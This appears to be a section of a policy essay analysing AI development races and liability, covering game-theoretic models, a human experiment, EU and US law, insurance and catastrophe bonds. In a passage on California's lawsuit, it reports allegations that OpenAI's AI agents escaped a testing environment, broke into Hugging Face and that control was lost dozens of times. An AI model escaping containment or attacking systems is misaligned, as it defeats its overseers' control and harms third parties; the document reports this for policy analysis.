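State sanctions also depend on somebody finding the violations. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model private regulators that check AI companies on a government's behalf and decide whether to invest in good detection. In the model, paying regulators only for the violations they catch is self-defeating, because good detection deters companies from unsafe work, leaving nothing to catch and no income to cover the cost of detection. The paper recommends paying regulators at all times unless they miss a violation they should have caught. The government then needs enough expertise to notice what they missed.

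### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested how people behave in a version of this race. Each participant played a company paired with a competitor. In each round, both chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead won 100 units, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

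The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 338, from 172 pairs. Participants chose unsafe development 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted safer play at 90 per cent than at 60. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction, and could easily have arisen by chance. Participants' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

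The 10 per cent group was less safe than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 per cent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits, the maximum risk has no significant effect.

The researchers emphasize findings from exploratory analysis. Participants were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe. The estimated effect on the log-odds is between 0.61 and 0.86, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe to between 65 and 70 per cent. The regression planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, gives an estimate of only 0.28, narrowly short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect differences between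 pairs.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. In one of the main regressions, each step of lead lowers the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.30 (p = 0.048), but only when both players have just been safe. In the others the effect is not significant, and in the simpler ones it has the opposite sign. The experiment also included no sanctions, rewards or pledges, so it can't show whether any of them would work on people.

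In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to risk and to their rivals, and rewording the game could change their choices. Some could repeat the rules but failed to track the state of the race. Such simulations are a poor substitute for evidence about companies.

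### A few firms that think ahead

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) relax the assumption that all firms are equally connected. In their simulations, unsafe play becomes less common if a few firms compete with many others while most compete with only a few, and the well-connected firms are a promising target for regulation. But these simulations still involve at least a hundred firms that copy one another, whereas there are only a handful of AI companies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all arms race, and that AI development need not follow this pattern.

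Bova and colleagues concede in *Both eyes open* that large firms may look further ahead and imitate less, but they defend the method as a useful first approximation. This defence is fair for the basic race. In the standard case, if the setback risk is below about 67 per cent, unsafe development gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so firms that calculate would race just as imitators do. Their behaviour would differ from that of imitators mainly when the risk is between 67 and 78 per cent, where two firms that trusted each other could both stay safe.

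The reply is less convincing for punishment between rivals. Under the sanction that costs each firm 1, a punisher loses 1 per round while it carries out the sanction, could earn 0.6 by ignoring the offence, and loses the race either way. Punishers in the evolutionary model still punish because their strategy is fixed. A firm that thinks ahead would punish only if it expected to gain later, as with a grim trigger. Yet if its threat were credible, a calculating rival would be easier to deter than a population of imitators, since unsafe development would stop being worthwhile at a setback risk of about 6 per cent instead of 60. The evolutionary models may therefore overestimate how readily rivals will punish each other and underestimate what a credible punishment can achieve. This favours sanctions by a state, which is not competing in the race and so cannot fall behind by punishing.

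## Strict liability when the first to deploy gains an advantage

To punish unsafe development, a state must first detect it. Strict liability avoids this problem because a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Economists usually advise setting the payment equal to the harm. In a race, that payment may be too low, because a careful firm also risks losing the prize, or too high, because a firm receives only part of the benefit from what it releases.

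### Damages above harm

Suppose the law in the two-firm example makes a firm that causes a disaster pay the others' full loss of 600, half of it to its rival and half to outsiders. Each extra hundredth of precaution then saves the firm 0.9 on average instead of 0.3, but it still lowers the firm's chance of the prize, which costs 0.2. The firm stops where the effort costs 0.7:

s = (90 − 20)/100 = 0.70.

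If only outsiders can claim, the firm pays 300 per disaster and stops at 0.40.

The contest effect keeps precaution at 0.70, below the social optimum of 0.90. By dropping from full precaution to none, a firm gains 20 in expected prize money at its rival's expense and causes 0.1 more disasters on average. It therefore gains 200 for each extra disaster, and damages must be 200 higher to cancel that gain. This brings the payment to 800 and raises precaution to (110 − 20)/100 = 0.90. In symbols, the payment is the harm to others plus kV/q.

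A firm gains from haste every time but pays only after a disaster, so the surcharge grows as disasters become rarer. If q were 0.01 instead of 0.1 and the harm stayed the same, the surcharge would be 2,000, more than three times the harm to others. With damages of 600, precaution of 0.01 would then save the firm 0.09 but cost it 0.2 in prize money, so the firm would take no precaution, although the socially optimal level would be 0.09.

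Oxford Law Blogs (2025) also lists the race for a first-mover advantage as a reason frontier AI firms underinvest in safety, separate from their inability to pay for a catastrophe. But a surcharge would be hard to fit into existing law. US courts sometimes award punitive damages above the harm, usually because the defendant behaved outrageously. A firm in the example would owe the extra 200 even if it had behaved exactly as society wanted. If the extra 200 went to the rival, the rival would collect 500 for a loss of 300 and profit from the disaster, so a fine paid to the state seems safer.

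In the original example, the surcharge adds little because damages of 600 already reduce the welfare loss from 64 to 4. The surcharge is essential only where the gain from haste is large compared with the expected harm.

### Damages below harm

Choi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a firm without rivals. In their model, the firm can sell a new technology for two periods, and the technology is unsafe with probability λ. If it is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain C in each period it is sold. If it is unsafe, deploying it causes a disaster that costs society D, of which the firm bears L. The firm can then withdraw the technology and prevent further harm.

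The firm can also spend the first period testing. A test never raises a false alarm, but it detects an unsafe technology only with probability β. If the test gives no warning, the firm deploys in the second period.

With only one period and no chance to test, the firm deploys if its expected profit, (1 − λ) − λL, is positive. This holds if λ is below 1/(1 + L). Society's expected gain is (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD, which is positive if λ is below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D). The two cut-offs are equal when

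L = D/(1 + C).

Suppose D is 10 and C is 1, so consumers gain as much as the firm. The rule gives L = 5. The firm's cut-off is then 1/(1 + 5) and society's is 2/(2 + 10), both equal to 1/6. If the firm had to pay the full 10, its cut-off would fall to 1/11. It would not release a technology with a 12 per cent risk, although society could expect to gain 0.56 from it.

Damages have to be below harm because the firm receives only half of the benefit. If it also bears only half of the harm, society's gain or loss from any decision is exactly twice the firm's, so both rank all the options in the same order. The rule therefore still works when the firm can test. With D = 10, C = 1, tests that catch 80 per cent of unsafe technologies and equal weight on the two periods, the formulas give:

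| | Deploys at once if the risk is below | Never deploys if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, L = 2 | 38% | 71% |
| Firm, L = 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Firm, L = 10 | 11% | 33% |
| Society's preference | 20% | 50% |

Testing first is best when the risk is between the two cut-offs. The cut-off for deploying at once is above 1/6 because deployment reveals for certain whether the technology is safe, while a test may miss the danger.

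The rule would be hard to apply, because whoever sets the damages would have to estimate how much consumers gain relative to the firm from a technology nobody has used yet. If consumers gained nine times as much as the firm, the right payment would be a tenth of the harm. Victims would also go partly uncompensated unless the state made up the difference. Choi and colleagues add up everyone's gains and losses, so the rule is the same whether the people harmed are customers or strangers who never benefited.

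The two-firm example calls for higher damages because it omits consumers' gains and includes a rival. Suppose instead that a firm moving from no precaution to full precaution would cost consumers 30 by delaying better products. The social optimum would fall to (90 − 30)/100 = 0.60, and the damages needed to reach it would be

600 + (20 − 30)/0.1 = 500.

If consumers lost exactly 20 from the delay, damages should equal the harm to others. Damages should be higher than that harm when a firm's haste makes its rival lose more than consumers gain, and lower when the rival loses less than consumers gain.

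### When two firms can deploy

The rest of the paper adds a second firm with its own technology. The two technologies may share the same flaws, since many AI products are adapted from a few underlying models. If both firms deploy in the same period, they split the market, and each bears half of the profit or loss it would have had alone. A firm that deploys a safe technology first keeps a share f of the market when its rival arrives. (Choi and colleagues call this share k, but it is unrelated to the k in the two-firm example.)

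Take the simplest case, where tests are perfect and either both technologies are safe or both are unsafe. Let L be 5, the correct level for a single firm, let f be 80 per cent, and let the risk be 20 per cent. A firm's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival deploys now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm deploys now | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Firm tests first | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Each firm does better by deploying now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore deploy and earn 0.30 each, though they would have earned 0.40 each if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

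Whether such a race occurs depends on two amounts. One is the expected loss from deploying an untested technology alone, E = λL − (1 − λ), which is 0.20 here. The other is the expected gain from getting ahead,

A = δ × (probability that both technologies are safe) × (f − 1/2),

where δ is the weight on the second period. In this case A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. With perfect tests, there are three possibilities when E is positive:

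- If A is greater than E, both firms deploy at once.
- If A is between E/2 and E, both may deploy or both may test, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If A is less than E/2, both test first.

The middle case is a race driven by fear of missing out. Neither firm would deploy alone, but each would deploy if it thought its rival was about to. For L = 5 and f = 80 per cent, the conditions give these ranges:

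| Risk that the technology is unsafe | Best for society and for joint profit | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16.7% | Deploy now | Deploy now |
| 16.7% to 20.6% | Test first | Deploy now |
| 20.6% to 24.2% | Test first | Both deploy now or both test |
| Above 24.2% | Test first | Test first |

A smaller first-mover advantage makes a race less likely. At a risk of 20 per cent, reducing f to 60 per cent lowers A to 0.08, and both firms test. Making the technologies less alike has a weaker effect. If their risks were independent, A would be 0.192, just below E, so a race would still be possible but no longer certain. Firms with similar technologies are more likely to race because a head start is worth most when the rival will also have a safe product to sell.

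The fear of missing out depends on the assumption that when two firms deploy together, each bears half of the loss. This makes sense if harm grows with the number of customers, but one runaway system might do the same damage whatever its market share. If each unsafe technology caused its full harm regardless of sales, a rival's presence would make deployment less attractive in the perfect-testing case, and this kind of race would disappear.

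### Too little deployment

Competition can also make firms too cautious when tests are unreliable. Suppose again that both technologies are safe or both are unsafe, but tests catch only 80 per cent of unsafe ones. Let f be 60 per cent, the risk 22 per cent and L still 5. Each firm's expected earnings are 0.23 if both deploy at once and 0.19 if both test first. If only one deploys at once, it can expect to earn 0.15, while its rival waits to see whether the technology is safe before entering and can expect 0.31. Both firms therefore test first, although each would earn more on average if both deployed at once.

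Each firm therefore waits, whatever its rival does. Immediate deployment would be better for society, because a real release is the only sure way to discover the danger and the firms can withdraw the technology afterwards. Choi and colleagues call this delay insufficient entry. Higher damages would make the firms even more reluctant to deploy.

When the two periods count equally and the technologies share the same risk, a race to the bottom is possible only if tests catch more than √(1/(2f)) of unsafe technologies, where f is the first-mover share. Insufficient entry is possible only if they catch fewer. This threshold is 91 per cent for a first-mover share of 60 per cent and 79 per cent for a share of 80 per cent. A race to the bottom can occur with good tests because the firms would jointly gain by waiting for the results, but each is tempted to deploy first. When tests are poor, the firms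 would jointly gain by trying the technology out, but entry can be insufficient because each wants the other to take the risk.

Choi and colleagues also study technologies that are only partly alike, setting the firm's liability equal to one period's profit. At a first-mover share of 70 per cent, a race to the bottom can occur at risks between 50 and 58 per cent, and insufficient entry between 58 and 73 per cent. Above 73 per cent, neither firm deploys early, which maximizes their joint profit. These ranges exclude races driven by fear of missing out, which occur more widely. The percentages are so high because the firms pay so little for a disaster, but the order of the outcomes still matters. Races in this model are a problem at moderate levels of danger, because firms voluntarily hold back when they expect to pay for a probable disaster.

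All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further harm. If the firm can't, early deployment loses its value as an experiment, and the case for waiting is stronger.

### Why correct liability doesn't stop the race

At L = 5, society's gain from each outcome is exactly twice the firms' joint profit, so liability would lead a common owner of both firms to choose what is best for society. Separate firms still race because of the contest effect. A head start wins customers from the rival, and damages don't change how the firms divide the market.

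Higher damages could offset the transfer, as the surcharge does in the two-firm example, but no single amount works perfectly in this model. With perfect tests, a shared risk and f = 80 per cent, raising L from 5 to 6.5 stops either firm from deploying alone at any risk above 1/6. A race driven by fear of missing out remains possible up to a risk of 19.8 per cent. Raising L to 8 prevents that race too, but the firms may then both hold back at risks between 14 and 16.7 per cent, where deployment is socially desirable. Both amounts are above the one set by the single-firm rule and below the full harm of 10, because the surcharge for the contest offsets only part of the discount for consumers' gains.

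Choi and colleagues leave L at the single-firm level and suggest ways to weaken the race. One is public support for open-source AI and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because cheap alternatives would make a head start less valuable. Another is to give academics more computing power and data, for instance through the National AI Research Resource in the United States, so that researchers try a wider range of technical approaches.

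These two aims may conflict. If more companies build on the same few open models, their products will share more flaws, and such similarity is the other cause of races in the model. Neither policy would have much effect on firms that rush because they expect their rivals to rush. This is one reason Choi and colleagues fall back on direct regulation such as the EU AI Act.

### Liability law at the end of 2026

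In the race models, a firm pays for any disaster it causes. Neither the European Union nor the United States makes frontier developers pay for all the harm their systems cause regardless of fault. The EU comes closer with Directive 2024/2853, which its member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for their financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in French. As the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains, the rules cover damage from defective products, so a claimant must show that the product was defective.

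Product liability also poorly fits harm that occurs before a product is on the market. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of a separate AI Liability Directive. Recent incidents had raised the question of who is responsible when a system does harm during testing. The withdrawn proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, so reviving it would not create strict liability either.

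Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagree about bringing AI liability rules back, so even a revival is uncertain. A Green member argued for treating AI like other goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

In the United States, strict liability already applies to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. It is unsettled whether either category covers the training or testing of an AI model. Several proposals in Congress would extend developers' liability in other ways:

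- In September 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
- At the end of that month, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when the systems are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.
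- In October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

None of these had become law by mid-November. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, are preparing further bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The duty of care in the Senate draft would be closer to negligence than strict liability.

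### California's suit against OpenAI

State governments have sued under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November over a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

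California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. He also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, the behaviour that race models predict.

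The case exposes a gap in Choi and colleagues' model, which assumes that testing never causes harm, though it may miss a danger. If tests can cause harm, a firm that delays its release to test for longer isn't necessarily safer, and liability that begins only at release won't cover harm done during testing.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI was at fault because it knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed signs that agents had escaped. If he wins on those grounds, careless developers will have more to fear, but the case won't establish that a careful developer must pay for an accident. The complaint's title doesn't list damages among the remedies, although Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the state is seeking them. The civil penalties sought in the complaint need not equal the victims' losses, so a court could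 in principle use them as the surcharge that a race requires.

A fault-based rule isn't necessarily worse than strict liability in a race. Suppose courts in the two-firm example made a firm pay for the others' loss of 600 only if its precaution was below 0.90. A firm that complied would pay no damages. A firm that fell short would do best at 0.70, but would still be 4 worse off than if it had complied. Both firms would therefore choose 0.90 without a surcharge, because even a small shortfall would make them liable for all the harm to others.

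This works only if courts know the right level of precaution and can tell whether a firm reached it. If courts defined reasonable care as the industry's usual practice, two firms racing at 0.10 would owe nothing. OpenAI came close to appealing to usual practice in its first response to the California suit. Barmann reports that a spokesperson said the state appeared to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

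## Liability when a disaster would bankrupt or destroy every firm

Damages deter a firm only up to the amount it can pay. In the two-firm example, strict liability for the others' full loss of 600 would raise precaution from 0.10 to 0.70. But suppose that each firm, after bearing its own loss, has only 250 left. It then treats a judgment of 600 as a judgment of 250. An extra hundredth of precaution saves it 0.55 on average instead of 0.9, and it stops at

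s = (55 − 20)/100 = 0.35.

The welfare loss is about 30, compared with 4 if the firm could pay in full. If a disaster leaves no court to hear the case, the firm expects to pay nothing, so precaution stays at 0.10 and the welfare loss stays at 64.

Real shortfalls could be much larger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Probably no AI company could pay for a disaster as costly as the pandemic.

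A firm in this position is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is planning a nuclear plant, which could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and it may then spend too little on running it safely. The two-firm example covers only too little spending on safety, because both firms are already in the race.

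Shavell also finds that limited assets do less damage under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes the required care is not liable. If courts in the two-firm example required precaution of 0.90, a firm would comply as long as it could pay about 490 of the 600. A firm with 250 would choose 0.35 instead, but it would comply if courts required only 0.72, which would reduce the welfare loss from 30 to about 3. Courts can therefore increase precaution by firms with few assets by lowering the standard, provided that the courts can measure precaution and still function after the disaster.

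### Liability compared with regulation

A regulator can require precaution before anyone is harmed, so it doesn't matter whether the firm could pay afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. On this basis, liability suits the typical accident, and regulation suits serious hazards to health or the environment.

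Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, formalizes part of this comparison. Firms in the model differ in how much harm they could do, but the regulator can't tell them apart, so it must set one standard for all. The best single standard is the one that suits the average firm, which makes less dangerous firms take too much care and lets more dangerous ones take too little. Liability lets each firm adjust to its own risk, but it deters less if the firm can't pay or may never be sued. Regulation is better when either problem is severe enough, or when the firms are much alike.

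Using both liability and regulation is often best. Liability pushes the more dangerous firms above the legal minimum for safety, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it would under regulation alone. Liability adds nothing only when it is very weak.

For catastrophic AI risks, most of these considerations favour regulation. The damages could exceed any company's assets, victims may struggle to trace the harm, and the few leading developers build similar systems. However, the companies understand their systems better than officials do, which favours liability. Friedman adds that a rule may be out of date by the time regulators write it.

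But a regulator doesn't have to know much to do better than liability that firms can't pay. In the two-firm example, any enforced standard above 0.35 gives a smaller welfare loss than liability capped at 250. If the firms could pay the full 600, the standard would have to exceed 0.70 to do better. A standard leaves one of the utility's mistakes uncorrected. As Shavell points out, a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it may take up a dangerous activity that isn't worth the risk.

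### When ruin cancels out

It might seem that a firm doesn't need the threat of damages if a disaster would destroy it anyway. David Tan, a finance researcher, disputes this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he last revised in May 2026. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI, whose value V changes over time. The first to deploy is the leader. It pays a cost I and, if the AGI is safe, collects V. The other player, the follower, gets nothing. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise each player suffers ruin, which costs it D. The expected payoffs are

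leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from ruin, so the condition reduces to πV > I. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, a player deploys as soon as V reaches 10/0.8 = 12.5. The leader then expects to gain 10 from the asset, pay 10 to deploy it and lose 20 to ruin. It accepts this expected net loss of 20 because it would also lose 20 on average if its rival went first.

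The leader doesn't break even until V reaches (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". Society's threshold, counting only the two players, is higher, at (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5, because their combined expected loss from ruin is 40. If the players are companies, 62.5 is only the joint-profit benchmark, and harm to outsiders would raise the social threshold further.

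If ruin were ten times as large (D = 1,000), the players would still deploy at 12.5, although the leader's break-even would rise to 262.5 and society's threshold to 512.5. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back can expect to survive, so ruin counts only against striking first. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

The argument compares deploying with watching a rival deploy, so it depends on what a player expects its rival to do. If the rival would hold back too, a player would lose nothing by waiting and would not accept an expected loss of 20 from deploying. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy by default, whereas countries in the model of Abraham and colleagues can still choose mutual restraint. Trust would be fragile in Tan's race, however, because at any value above 12.5 a player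 that expects its rival to deploy soon does better to deploy first.

The prospect of ruin can even speed up deployment if each player thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75. Deploying first then appears to reduce its expected loss from ruin by 5, so it deploys at a value of 6.25 instead of 12.5. If it puts the rival's chance at 70 per cent, it would deploy an asset worth nothing to keep the rival from going first. If both players thought themselves safer, both would rush, and at least one would be wrong.

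### When a firm's own precaution changes the risk

In the two-firm example, harm that falls on both firms still affects how much precaution they take. If each firm's own loss in a disaster doubled from 300 to 600, its precaution while racing would rise from 0.10 to 0.40. Each firm chooses how likely its own system is to cause a disaster, and a worse disaster makes every bit of precaution more valuable. Firms in Gan's model also respond to the danger. In Tan's basic model, however, the chance of safety at any given moment is the same whoever deploys. A player affects only who gets the prize, so it has no reason to consider the size of the disaster.

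Both results can hold, because fear of a shared disaster may make companies build a system more carefully without making them less eager to release it first. Which effect matters more depends on how much of the danger a company can remove by its own work before a rival deploys.

The models differ on what would follow a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alerts people to the danger. In the two-firm example, the firms would take more precautions at once. Tan predicts that a warning shot wouldn't slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs, because it would only raise the players' estimates of D. Tan's evidence is that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, as researchers were raising the alarm. But people also came to expect more from AI in those years, which would explain the acceleration equally well.

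### The double-liability rule

Tan next makes the leader pay a private liability P if its AGI proves unsafe. The follower pays nothing, so P doesn't cancel, and the leader deploys when V reaches

[I + (1 − π)P]/π.

Society's threshold has the same form, with 2D in place of P. The two thresholds are equal when P = 2D, or 200 in the example. Ordinarily a firm would owe only its rival's loss of 100, because it already bears its own. Here its own loss doesn't deter it, so liability has to cover both losses. By the same reasoning, a race among five players would require P = 5D.

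Liability at this level moves the suicide region upwards, to values where deployment is no longer a loss for society, but it does not eliminate the region, contrary to Tan's conclusion. It raises the value at which the leader deploys to 62.5, but it also makes deployment more expensive for the leader, whose break-even value rises to (10 + 60)/0.8 = 87.5. The gap between the two values is still 25, and at 62.5 the leader still deploys at an expected loss of 20.

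The remaining loss arises because the leader pays the state rather than the follower. If it paid the follower, a liability of 100 would be enough to eliminate this loss. A disaster would then leave the follower no worse off, so a firm would no longer fear letting its rival go first, and the leader would deploy only when it expected to break even.

Sharing the prize has the same effect. Tan finds that the follower's share must be

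S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is 20/50, or 40 per cent, in the example. The formulas give these results:

| Remedy | Players deploy at | Leader breaks even at | Expected payoff of each player at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 37.5 | −20 |
| Leader owes the state 200 if its AGI is unsafe | 62.5 | 87.5 | −20 |
| Leader owes the follower 100 if its AGI is unsafe | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
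| Follower gets 40 per cent of the asset | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |

Compensating the follower after a disaster works only if both players survive and the leader can pay. Sharing the prize avoids this problem because the winner shares it only if there is no disaster. But as with windfall clauses, the winner may refuse to pay.

### A bond that works as a fine

Tan recognizes that nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster. Tan therefore proposes that a developer hand over capital to an independent custodian or a separate legal entity before it deploys. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not harm followed.

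A bond of 2D would be five times too large. The 2D formula applies when the leader pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in five, but a developer that skips certification always pays the bond. A certain payment of 40 deters as much as a one-in-five chance of paying 200.

A certified developer pays nothing even if its system fails. If certification guaranteed a 95 per cent chance of safety, the players would deploy certified systems at a value of 10.5, below society's threshold of about 21 for such systems. The bond would make deployment safer but wouldn't stop it from coming too early.

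The bond is in effect a fine for breaking a minimum standard, and its right size depends on what a developer gains by breaking that standard. In Tan's model, a player whose rival would otherwise deploy gains πV − I, regardless of D. This gain is 40 when the asset value V is 62.5 and 790 when V is 1,000. A fine that works today could therefore become too small as AGI becomes more valuable. Tan concedes that a developer might accept losing the bond as the price of dominance.

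Tan also admits that no one could post twice the cost of global ruin, so the rule is meant to show a direction, and 2D is a realistic target only for disasters that people would survive. Partial liability still helps within the model. A liability of 50, a quarter of the full amount, would double the value at which players deploy, from 12.5 to 25.

### Does deep uncertainty help?

Tan nevertheless argues that liability can deter existential disasters as well as smaller ones. A developer about to deploy faces Knightian uncertainty, meaning it can't put reliable odds on the possible outcomes. It can't tell whether a failure would be survivable, so it can't ignore the worst case. Both kinds of disaster would come from the same flaw, and precautions against one also protect against the other.

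Liability for smaller disasters can also reduce the risk of larger ones that have the same cause. If an AI system that escapes control might either damage a power grid or end civilization, a company that tries to prevent an escape because it fears a lawsuit over the grid will also make the worse outcome less likely.

The appeal to uncertainty adds little to this. Whatever odds a developer puts on ruin, it knows that it would pay no damages afterwards. A developer that assumed the worst would expect to pay less, because no courts would be left to award damages. In Tan's basic model, it would also assume the worst about its rival's deployment, so ruin would again cancel out of its decision. The bond remains effective because the developer has handed over the money in advance.

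Some disasters would leave no courts to hear the case, and courts could try to make up for this by awarding higher damages after the others. If half of all disasters in the two-firm example left no courts, damages in the other half would have to double to 1,200 to keep precaution at 0.70. A firm with only 250 could pay no more than that in the cases that reached court, so it would expect to pay 125 per disaster and would choose precaution of 0.225.

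### Asset requirements and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could instead keep firms from taking risks they can't pay for. One way is to require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this with compulsory insurance. In its model, an asset requirement excludes the people with the least to lose, who would be the most careless. But it doesn't make those who remain more careful, and it also excludes some people whose activity is worth the risk. The best requirement is therefore always less than the full harm an accident would cause.

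Requiring frontier AI developers to hold trillions of dollars would amount to a ban. A requirement of tens of billions would admit the largest technology companies and exclude smaller developers. Fewer racers would lower the risk in Gan's model, but the rule would also protect the incumbents. A company with tens of billions would still be judgment-proof in a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

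Insurance lets a firm cover harm that it couldn't pay for itself, but firms with few assets won't choose to buy enough of it. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. This person can't lose more than $30,000, so 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses they would never have to pay. The law would therefore have to make insurance compulsory, and the result would then depend on whether insurers can observe what precautions firms take.

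If insurers can observe how much precaution a firm takes, they charge careful firms less. In the two-firm example, a firm fully insured against the others' loss of 600 would see its premium fall by 0.6 for each extra hundredth of precaution, just as its expected damages would if it could pay them itself. It would choose 0.70. If insurers can't observe precaution, the premium doesn't depend on what the firm does, and the insurer pays all the damages. The firm would then choose 0.10, below the 0.35 it would choose with no insurance and 250 of its own money at stake. Shavell concludes that an asset requirement may be the better policy in that case.

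Insurers of AI companies could check whether a company had commissioned outside tests, but they would find it harder to judge whether its researchers had looked seriously for problems. They also have almost no past losses on which to base their prices. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that major insurers are trying out policies for chatbot errors, where they can identify the victims and measure the harm. Catastrophes that cross borders are much harder to insure, partly because countries differ in their compensation rules and the strength of their courts.

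Shavell also considers penalizing a firm's parent company or managers. A court can hold a parent company liable for harm its subsidiary causes, which gives the parent a reason to control the subsidiary. Criminal penalties can deter managers whose company has no assets left to lose, though prison is costly for society. Neither threat would do much to deter someone who expected to die in the disaster.

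### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might cover risks that are too large for insurers. Catastrophe bonds already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors put money into it as collateral. The developer pays them a high yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, the entity uses the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose their money.

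Tan also calls the proposed deposit a catastrophe bond, but its incentives are nearly the opposite of an ordinary catastrophe bond's. Tan's developer risks its own capital, whereas in an ordinary catastrophe bond the investors take the loss and the developer is protected. An ordinary bond on its own therefore weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. The proposal is meant to correct this by linking each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices. The bond then works like insurance in which the insurer can observe precautions, and it depends just as heavily on how well they are observed.

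The sums are also small. In AI Frontiers' example, five companies each pay $10 million a year. Investors would want a return of 10 to 14 per cent, so these payments would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral, at most 0.4 per cent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Even if a careless company had to pay double, the extra $10 million would hardly affect when it released a leading model. Regulators could require much more cover, though, and the proposal envisages a market of $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

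The bond could pay out when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources beyond a set limit, would be faster, but it is difficult to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. The bond could also pay out when total AI losses across the industry pass a set amount. That avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but, as AI Frontiers acknowledges, it weakens each company's reason to be careful.

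### Making rivals pay

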